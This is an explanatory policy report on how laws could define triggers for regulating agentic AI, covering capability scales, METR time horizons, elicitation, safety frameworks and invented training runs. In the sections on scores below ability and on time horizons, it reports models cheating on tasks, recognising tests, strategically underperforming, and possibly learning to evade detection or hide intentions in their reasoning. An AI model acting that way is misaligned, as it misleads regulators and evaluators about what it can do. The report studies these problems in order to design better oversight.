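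Burden and colleagues' measuring method could still be useful for agents. A language model rates more than 16,000 test questions for how much of each ability they demand. A model's level in an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Burden and colleagues would tie these levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. When models master the old questions, the authority can add harder ones and rate them on the same scale, which deals with saturation better than a percentage score does. The top of the scale is hard to check, because confirming directly that only one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would take an impractical number of volunteers. They would extrapolate from easier questions instead.

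Which models would fall into a legal category based on these levels again depends heavily on the threshold, which they leave to the authorities. Of the 15 models they analysed, eight had an average level of at least 3.5, four reached 4.0 and only one reached 4.5. With a threshold of 4.0, GPT-4o would narrowly miss at 3.90, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would pass at 4.13. Few people would call the small model general-purpose but not GPT-4o, so a threshold of 4.0 on these four abilities would not match the ordinary meaning of the term.

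Agentic training would not change the chatbot's status under this framework, because it was already general-purpose. A model built only for coding might become general-purpose if the training taught it many other kinds of work. Researchers have since presented the framework at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, as *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, with essentially the same four abilities. The Commission's working criterion for a general-purpose model is still based on compute and the type of output.

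### When changed behaviour makes a new model

Another study, the Joint Research Centre's *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), applies most directly to the chatbot's case. It proposes treating a modified model as new when its behaviour differs enough from the original's. Supervised training, RL and distillation all count as modifications, so a developer would gain nothing by relabelling one as another. Training a model to use tools also counts, but scaffolding, better prompts and access to new tools do not, because they leave the model itself unchanged.

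The preferred measure compares the two models' levels in the same four abilities. It adds up the absolute differences:

d = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + |C₃ − C′₃| + |C₄ − C′₄|,

where C is a level before the modification and C′ the level after it. Suppose the chatbot's levels were 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.1 before agentic training and 4.1, 4.2, 3.9 and 4.2 afterwards. The distance is 0.3, which a regulator might well ignore. If the profile also included planning, and that level rose from 2.5 to 4.0, the distance would be 1.8. The study accepts a "minor decrease in sensitivity" from using four abilities instead of the longer list. For agentic training, the loss could be most of the change.

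With this sum, an authority can keep a running total when a developer improves a model in several small steps. The distances add up to the total change since the original, as long as every step moves the abilities in the same direction. But the sum counts losses as well as gains, so a compressed version that had become worse at everything could count as a new model. A rule meant to find new agents should count only increases.

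The alternative compares individual answers. Two models can both get 80% of a test right while making quite different mistakes, and a comparison of ability levels would miss this. The study suggests a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would choose the same answer. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agreed on 90%, κ would be (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. Identical models would score 1. A modified model would count as new if its κ were low enough.

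CAPA can detect narrow changes if the authority chooses the right questions, so it is more promising than the ability profile for finding a new specialist skill. But it was designed for multiple-choice tests, whereas an agent's task has no fixed set of answers, and two agents can reach the same result by very different routes. An extension to other formats exists, but its inventors have not tested it. CAPA also registers differences in answers whether or not the model has improved, so a new writing style that changed the answers might affect the score as much as a new skill.

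Testing both versions of every modified model would be a burden, so the study considers indicators that are easier to measure, such as the compute or data used. It proposes experiments to find which ones predict a change in behaviour. Researchers would apply one kind of training in different amounts to several models and measure how much their abilities changed. Only an indicator that predicted the change well would get a threshold. The Commission's one-third rule uses compute as its indicator, but LIMI suggests that this would predict agentic gains poorly, since a tiny amount of training had a large effect.

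The study sets no threshold, and the Commission has kept its one-third rule. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the purpose and risk category of agentic systems can be especially hard to determine when developers change the systems or use them in new settings.

### Adding safety tests to capability tests

A model's general ability only partly indicates the harm it might do. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a dual trigger that combines capability tests with tests for specific dangers from the draft Code of Practice: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

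All general-purpose models would first go through a cheap screen that included capability benchmarks of the kind Hobbhahn and colleagues propose and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in simulated conversations. A model with low capability scores and no warning signs would normally need no further testing. Models that crossed the capability threshold or were intended for a sensitive field, such as medical diagnosis, would go on to more expensive safety tests. Experts would decide what counts as a warning sign.

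For the chatbot, the quick test for loss of control is the most valuable part because it could reveal a dangerous change that barely affected the exam scores. But someone would have to repeat the test after the new training, and Vanschoren does not specify what would require this. He recommends continuous monitoring after release, which would need a rule, such as repeating the test after any training on long tasks. Under that rule, the training method would again determine when to run a capability test.

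It is also unclear how the two sets of results would decide a model's final status. If the heavier duties applied only to models with both high capability and demonstrated harmful behaviour, a very capable agent could avoid them by behaving well in the tests, which is the weakness Cohen warns about. Such a rule would also be hard to reconcile with the Commission's current position that safeguards do not disprove a model's underlying ability. It would be safer to apply the duties to models that meet either condition, so that good test behaviour would not exempt a strong model and a weaker one could still be covered if it behaved harmfully.

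Vanschoren acknowledges that tests for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage in 2025, although those for cyberattacks are fairly well developed. His main example of a test for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an agent can complete. This is a test of ability, but an agent that can work alone for a day may still be willing to stop when told. Many other safety tests cover only narrow problems, and some use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

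Officials are still working on how to run such tests. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. The dual trigger does not appear to have become a rule.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (May 2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model, under existing law because it could help with some stages of creating a biological threat. ESM3 was trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute needed for the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission would learn almost nothing about the biological danger from a score based on general knowledge and coding. The same would be true of an agent trained to do one dangerous kind of work very well.

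## Measuring agentic capability by task length, and why scores can be too low

A capability-based trigger for agents needs tasks that a model can complete only by acting over many steps. The leading measure is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Lawmakers would find a threshold in working hours much easier to understand than a weighted sum of exam results. But the estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, and a model can score well below its real ability.

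### From human working time to a horizon

METR's suite for most of 2026 contained 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The professionals average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

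METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people take 2, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is about 5 hours (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16), while the ordinary average is 7.3 hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. Human times are missing most often for the long tasks that matter most for a legal threshold. When METR (2026) announced this version of the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

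The AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, so doubling a task's length has the same effect on the odds of success whether the task started at one hour or at ten. A computer finds the h and β that best fit the observed successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half, so METR reads the 50% horizon off the point where the curve crosses 50%.

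Suppose h is 10 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to the slope METR found for some recent models. The model would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of hundred-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. A statute that referred to "eight-hour tasks" without specifying a success rate would be badly ambiguous, because a model with this slope would need a 50% horizon of eight hours to complete half of those tasks, but about 80 hours to complete 80% of them.

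A model with a 50% success rate may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The estimates for 2026

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally, because the model had solved nearly all the tasks in the suite and there were too few long ones to show the limit of its ability.

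METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found that OpenAI's model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes.

| Model and method | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Progress the interval spans, if horizons double every 4 months |
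|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 15 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 12 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 39 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. In May it had warned that this suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

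In November METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure. An eight-hour threshold would have separated the very best models from the rest at the start of 2026, but by the end of the year those at the frontier had far exceeded it.

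### What a time horizon does not show

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A law that used the time horizon would therefore cover different agents from one that used Osogami's limit on unsupervised actions.

A long time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that the agent can do a day's work in any given job. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who knew the code would often be faster.

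The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, eight hours on the benchmark scale would correspond to about 15 minutes of real research work. This is a good reason not to describe a statutory threshold as "a day's work", although the comparison does not directly test METR's measurements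 because Naam estimated the horizons from a different index.

For a declaration duty, the narrow range of tasks is a bigger problem than exaggerated horizons. If benchmark horizons are longer than real ones, some developers will file early, which is a small burden. But an agent trained to negotiate contracts or run an office might do poorly on METR's software tasks and never come to the authority's attention. A horizon trigger would need separate task suites for other kinds of work, and someone would first have to pay people to do those tasks.

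### A legal trigger at eight hours

Suppose a law requires a declaration for every model with a 50% horizon of at least eight hours. A new model's horizon is estimated at 10 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 20. The developer declines to file because the data are consistent with 5 hours, but the regulator replies that they are equally consistent with 20.

Going from 5 to 20 hours takes two doublings, or eight months if horizons double every four months. That is enough time for a leading company to release several models. Four months is a reasonable figure because *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months on the standard assumption of exponential growth, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

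Treating the interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a 74% chance that the true horizon is above eight hours. That would satisfy a court that required "more likely than not", but not one that required near certainty. More argument about this one test would not settle the dispute, so the statute has to specify how to treat the uncertainty.

For a model with equally uncertain results, the duty begins at a central estimate of 16 hours if the regulator must show that the whole interval lies above eight hours, but at four hours if the developer must show that it lies below eight. The choice of who must prove it moves the trigger by the same eight months.

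The choice between the top and bottom of the interval also affects how carefully developers will test. If a rule uses the bottom end, developers have a reason to run few tests, because poor data widens the interval and lowers that end. Under a rule based on the top end, better testing narrows the interval and can free a weaker model from the duty to declare. The top end is the better choice for a declaration, since an unnecessary filing does little harm.

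A few tasks can decide whether a real model reaches the law's eight-hour threshold. In its note on modelling assumptions (2026), METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks. The estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

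Other choices could also give a developer's lawyers something to argue about:

- Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.
- Correcting a mistake in METR's earlier calculations lowered them by up to 20%.
- Errors in the human times may inflate the leading horizons by enough to justify a reduction of about 30%, although METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

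The regulator could find adjustments that raise the time horizons instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people who tried a task and failed, since their failures suggest that some tasks are harder than the successful times imply. This raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

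Much of this dispute would go away if the law directed the authority to publish the curve, the rules on cheating and the list of tasks before anyone runs the test. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its intervals reflect how much the estimate might change with a new set. If the law names the set, a court has to decide only how the model does on those tasks. That would make the result more certain in court, though no better at predicting how the model does on other work.

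A fixed set of tasks also becomes outdated. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Unless the authority also adjusted the threshold, such a change would create or remove legal duties for some models that had not changed.

A relative threshold may be more stable than one in hours. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error in the human times tends to shift all the models in the same direction. Lawmakers could require developers to declare any model that does at least as well as a named reference model on the same tasks, as Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for general capability. The public would then no longer have a threshold in hours.

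If lawmakers prefer a threshold in hours, they should avoid a very short one. Nguyen and Fithian found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time it takes a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In the current data, an eight-hour threshold is outside the range where difficulty hardly changes.

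### Why a model scores below its ability

Apart from the uncertainty described above, tests often fail to bring out all of a model's ability. The tester may do a poor job, the developer may want a low score, or the model may behave differently because it is being tested.

To elicit a model's abilities well, METR first tries it on a small set of practice tasks, chooses scaffolding that suits it and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. METR then runs the main tasks and checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and a "railfree" version of the model. A tester without such access might mistake a safety refusal for an inability to do the task. DeepSeek-R1 ranked implausibly low in the EU demonstration because a token limit cut off its answers.

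METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, which can also lower the model's score. When a model takes a forbidden shortcut, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have solved the task without one. The rule is sensible if the aim is to measure useful work, but it may understate ability. METR's standard method produces the lowest of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer that wants a low score can get one in many ways without falsifying anything, because it decides how much effort to spend and which version to submit. There is little evidence of companies doing this, and they have had little reason to, since high scores help them sell models and low scores have rarely brought any legal benefit. A capability-based trigger would change that incentive. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes one precaution, a checklist of questions about GPT-5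 for OpenAI to answer. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, but they were still OpenAI's own account.

Evaluators have also found that some models recognise tests and score below their ability. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged it unlikely that the model was strategically underperforming. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of the test environment. It warned that if later models showed fewer bad tendencies, they might only have become better at evading detection, and that ordinary testing before release could not determine whether this had happened.

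Reading a model's reasoning is useful as long as the reasoning remains honest. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. If Cohen is right that no test can show that a sufficiently advanced agent is safe, this precaution will eventually fail too. For now, regulators can read the reasoning to investigate a suspiciously low score.

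### The quarrel over Claude Mythos Preview

The argument over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that a capability claim can remain in dispute even when nobody is trying to avoid a law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to selected organisations. Some suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated. *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by Marcus, quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

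The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks and called the model a step up from earlier ones. However, Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

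Some of the disagreement came from people testing different models under the same name. An early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, and the difference became clear once researchers had harder tests.

Epoch AI was much less sure about Anthropic's other claim, that the model was far better at finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much funding. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found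 one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

People also disagreed about the baseline for calling something a leap. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, though its hacking skills had still become frightening. Whether a law applies depends only on whether the model has crossed the threshold, not on whether its progress was surprising.

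Even that would have been difficult in April. A statute with a threshold for "advanced hacking ability" would have had to specify the version, the skill, the testing budget and the counting rule. Some of the OpenAI results in Epoch AI's index count a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, while most of the other benchmarks count a single attempt. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt would score 20% with one attempt and 93% with 12.

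### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Several developers already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in areas that include cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

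The thresholds describe what a model could do, and the company uses test scores as evidence of whether a model fits them. This lets the company consider everything it knows, including how its own staff use the model, but leaves much to judgment. METR trusted none of its own horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

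METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) also relied on several kinds of evidence. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of the model's results on one training-speed task and what Anthropic said in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

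Lawmakers could require a declaration whenever a developer treats a model as having reached a threshold in its own framework. That decision leaves records that an inspector can check, and a developer would find it awkward to tell its board that a model was dangerous and tell the authority that it was not. But the developer writes the framework, so it could raise its thresholds or postpone a decision, and two developers with equally capable agents could have different duties. The rule would work better as an addition to a threshold that the authority sets.

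### Margins, outside testers and penalties

A safety margin means setting the trigger below the level that causes concern, to allow for measurement errors and progress between tests. Suppose the authority is concerned about agents with an eight-hour horizon, estimates may be too low by a factor of two, and each developer tests its newest model every four months. Horizons double once in that time, so the trigger should be at 8 ÷ (2 × 2) = 2 hours. Testing every month would allow a higher trigger of about 3.4 hours and cause fewer false alarms.

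A margin can make up for ordinary noise and moderately poor elicitation, but not for a test that cuts off most of a model's answers or a model that underperforms by an unknown amount. A margin wide enough for those cases would cover nearly every agent.

Outside testers are a better remedy for weak elicitation, because they test models from many companies and gain nothing from a low score. They still depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Testers had much deeper access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could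 help its competitors.

A statute could give testers rights that these voluntary agreements do not, including the right to test the strongest internal version and to report their conclusions to the authority without the developer's approval. Trade secrets could stay in the confidential part of the report. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes two standards that the law could build on, one for reporting evaluations (STREAM) and one for independent testing (AEF-1). Testers' limited capacity would still be a problem. When METR last updated its horizon page in May, it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

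Penalties for poor elicitation discourage developers from aiming for a low score, but they should depend on how the developer tested, since an honest test can also produce a low score. The law could require developers to record the scaffolding, the token budget, the number of attempts and the version they used. If a customer later gets a much higher score by letting the agent keep notes, and the developer never tried this obvious step, a fine would be fair. If the improvement came from a method invented after release, the developer should only have to update its declaration.

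Penalties work less well when a model underperforms on its own initiative. Its developer may not know, and a fine for every case would give companies a reason not to look. The law should instead require developers to report any sign that a model has held back, and punish them for concealing it. The authority could then treat the score as a minimum estimate of the model's capability and ask for further tests.

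## Three training runs tested under each rule

The main rules lead to very different results for the same training run. The following three runs are invented:

- **Run A:** A company downloads another developer's open model, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP before any international agreement existed. It adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP of RL on long tasks with tools.
- **Run B:** A company downloads the same model and adds 2 × 10^22 FLOP of supervised training on transcripts of a stronger agent at work.
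- **Run C:** A developer trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on general data, then tunes it lightly to suit people's preferences. The training contains no agent tasks.

By Scher and colleagues' figure, the open model took about as much computation as DeepSeek-V3. At the chip price used earlier for SB 1047, Run C would cost about $250 million. The added training would cost about $670,000 in Run A, if the chips ran at 15% of their rated speed, and about $25,000 in Run B, if they ran at 40%. Only the companies behind the two cheaper runs want an agent.

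A time-horizon trigger also needs test results. Suppose testers estimate 50% horizons of 12 hours for Run A, 7 hours for Run B and 2 hours for Run C. The table gives each run an interval from half to double the estimate, a width METR says is common.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 *Science* proposal | Unclear: probably a long-term planning agent, but the proposal sets no limit to compare with 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Unclear: the model copies an agent, not a person | Probably not covered, despite having the most computation |
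| Draft superintelligence agreement | Banned: 2 × 10^23 is above the post-training limit of 10^23 | Report and wait for approval: 2 × 10^22 is between 10^22 and 10^23 | Banned: 2 × 10^26 is 200 times the limit of 10^24 |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered: 3 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^23 = 3.2 × 10^24, below 10^26 | Not covered: 3 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^22 = 3.02 × 10^24 | Covered: 2 × 10^26 is twice the threshold |
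| EU AI Act | No notification: 2 × 10^23 ÷ 3 × 10^24 = 6.7%, below one third | No notification: 2 × 10^22 ÷ 3 × 10^24 = 0.67% | Notification: 2 × 10^26 is 20 times the threshold of 10^25 |
| Eight-hour time horizon | Unclear: 12 hours, interval 6 to 24 | Unclear: 7 hours, interval 3.5 to 14 | Not covered: 2 hours, interval 1 to 4 |

### The unclear results

Run A is the closest of the three to what the *Science* proposal was written to cover. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the ban should apply to systems "explicitly designed to be maximally competent at pursuing long-term goals". A company that rewards a model for finishing long tasks is designing it for something close to that, although the company could argue that a task lasting an afternoon is not a long-term goal. Even if the company lost that argument, the regulator would still have to decide whether 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP is too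 much.

Run B is harder to classify. Cohen's exemption for imitation rests partly on how people have behaved. That gives no reassurance about an agent trained by RL, so it is doubtful that a model copying one should be exempt. But the company can truthfully say that it never rewarded a plan for working.

The time-horizon rule is precise, but its results are unclear because the measurement is imprecise. If each interval comes from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the true horizon is above eight hours is about 87% for Run A and 35% for Run B. A rule based on the central estimate would cover only Run A, one based on the top of the interval would cover both, and one based on the bottom would cover neither.

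More long tasks would narrow the interval. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. An interval that wide would still leave Run B's status uncertain.

### Why the rules give different results

Much of the difference comes from how each rule treats the added computation. The draft agreement counts only Run A's 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is twice the amount it permits. The EU guidelines divide that figure by the original model's computation, which gives a small fraction. SB 53 adds the two together, and the total is about 3% of its threshold.

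The European Commission uses a fraction because a fixed limit would be stricter for larger models, which take more computation to train on the same amount of data. This reasoning is fair if the amount of data is a good guide to how much the model changes. LIMI's 78 records suggest that it often isn't a good guide for agents.

The EU result can also depend on what the company knows. If it neither knew nor could estimate how much computation the open model took, its limit would be the guidelines' fallback figure of about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Run A uses six times that much, so the company would become the provider of a general-purpose model and have to document its changes, although it still would not have to notify the Commission. Only computation that contributes directly to updating the model counts towards the limit, and it is unclear whether that includes generating the attempts in RL. Even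 if only a quarter of Run A's computation counted, the company would be over the limit. An ordinary gap in the company's knowledge would therefore be enough to make it a provider, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The rules also have different aims. The draft agreement is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, whether through agents or anything else, so it covers all three runs. Its definitions also treat unauthorised development above the limits as aimed at creating superintelligence, so the developer of Run C, who wanted a chatbot, would be in the same legal position as somebody trying to build superintelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that they generally favour lower compute thresholds than existing legislation does.

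California's legislators deliberately left runs like A and B out of SB 53. In the law's opening findings, reproduced by AGORA, they say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledge that these companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

A further reason is that legal triggers such as the EU threshold assume that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues. This assumption used to be reasonable, and it was convenient for regulators, who could track the chips and energy that large runs need. It makes Run C by far the most important of the three, but in the invented test results Run C produces the weakest agent, and Run B produces a much better one for a ten-thousandth of the cost.

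### The arithmetic of two triggers

No single rule in the table gives early notice of Runs A and B without also banning Run C or requiring permission. Combining triggers might do better. Suppose a method-based trigger misses 30% of agentic runs, a capability-based trigger misses 20%, and each raises a false alarm for 10% of other runs. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error by one trigger doesn't make an error by the other more or less likely, the combined rates are easy to calculate.

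When either trigger is enough, the rule misses a run only if both triggers miss it:

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6%.

When the rule requires both, it covers a run only if both triggers detect it, so it misses

1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.44, or 44%.

By the same reasoning, the false alarm rate is 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19% when either is enough, and 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% when the rule requires both.

These percentages can mislead because most training runs are probably not agentic. Suppose developers do 1,000 runs in a year and 100 are agentic.

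| Rule | Agentic runs covered, out of 100 | Other runs covered, out of 900 | Agentic share of all covered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method alone | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| Capability alone | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Either | 94 | 171 | 35% |
| Both | 56 | 9 | 86% |

Under the "either" rule, an authority would find nearly every agent, but about two thirds of its files would be about something other than agents. Under the "both" rule, almost all of its files would be about agents, but it would miss 44 of the 100 agents.

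### When one developer tries to avoid both

The method and capability triggers are unlikely to fail independently when the same company chooses the training method and runs the tests. A company that wants to avoid a declaration can replace RL with supervised training on filtered attempts, then test the model with a tight token limit, so that the run meets neither trigger.

Suppose that developers of this kind carry out 10 of the 100 agentic runs and always avoid both triggers, while the overall miss rates stay at 30% and 20%. The method-based trigger then misses 20 of the other 90 runs, and the capability-based trigger misses 10 of them. If those errors are independent, both triggers miss about 20 × 10 ÷ 90 = 2.2 of the 90. Adding the 10 deliberate cases gives 12.2, about twice the 6 expected if all misses were independent, and most of these runs belong to the developers an authority has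 most reason to watch. An authority that checked each trigger separately would still find miss rates of 30% and 20%, so it would not notice the extra runs missed by both.

Under the "both" rule, the same overlap lowers missed runs from 44 to about 38. This improvement is misleading because a developer would need to avoid only one trigger and would choose the easier one. The overall miss rates would probably soon change.

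Both rules can also miss the same training run because of an honest error. A company might train an agent to negotiate contracts, using records of past negotiations, and think of it as office software. The company would not declare any agentic training, and the agent would score low on a capability test made up of programming tasks.

The overlap shrinks if different people supply the evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, without an independent technical way to check them. But cloud companies already record their customers' chip-hours for billing. Researchers have also built classifiers that identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

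Run A would take about 375,000 chip-hours, which should be easy to see in a cloud provider's bills. The bills would not show whether the developer had used RL or trained an agent, so an inspector would still have to look at the code and data. If an outside tester then measured the model's capability, a dishonest developer would have to mislead the cloud provider, the inspector and the tester, instead of just falsifying two forms. These checks work less well if the developer owns its chips or splits the work among several cloud providers. They also do little about Run B, whose 14,000 chip-hours would hardly stand out.

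### Three ways to combine the triggers

The "either" rule is one possible design. Another uses method as a filter, so that only developers who report agentic training have to test their models, and only those whose models reach the capability threshold file a declaration. A staged design requires a short declaration before agentic training and a capability test afterwards, with heavier duties for models that reach the threshold. On the same assumptions, including independent errors, the designs compare as follows:

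| Design | Agentic runs declared, out of 100 | Declared before training | Other runs declared, out of 900 | Capability tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either trigger is enough | 94 | 70 | 171 | 840 |
| Method filters for capability | 56 | 0 | 9 | 160 |
| Method early, capability later | 70 | 70 | 90 | 160 |

The "either" design requires developers to test every run that the method-based trigger does not cover. If each test took a week, 840 of them would take one team about 16 years, compared with three years for 160. Much of this work would fall on companies with no interest in agents. The regulator would have to read 265 declarations and would learn of 24 of the agents only after training. A minimum size would reduce the burden. A minimum of 10^22 FLOP, for example, would still cover Runs A and B but exclude projects such as AgentFounder and LIMI.

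The filter requires the least work from both sides. But a run has to pass two stages before anyone declares it, so the numbers are the same as for requiring both triggers. The authority also gets no notice before training. Testing first and asking about method afterwards would identify the same 56 agents but require 1,000 tests, so it makes sense to start with the easier question, which is method.

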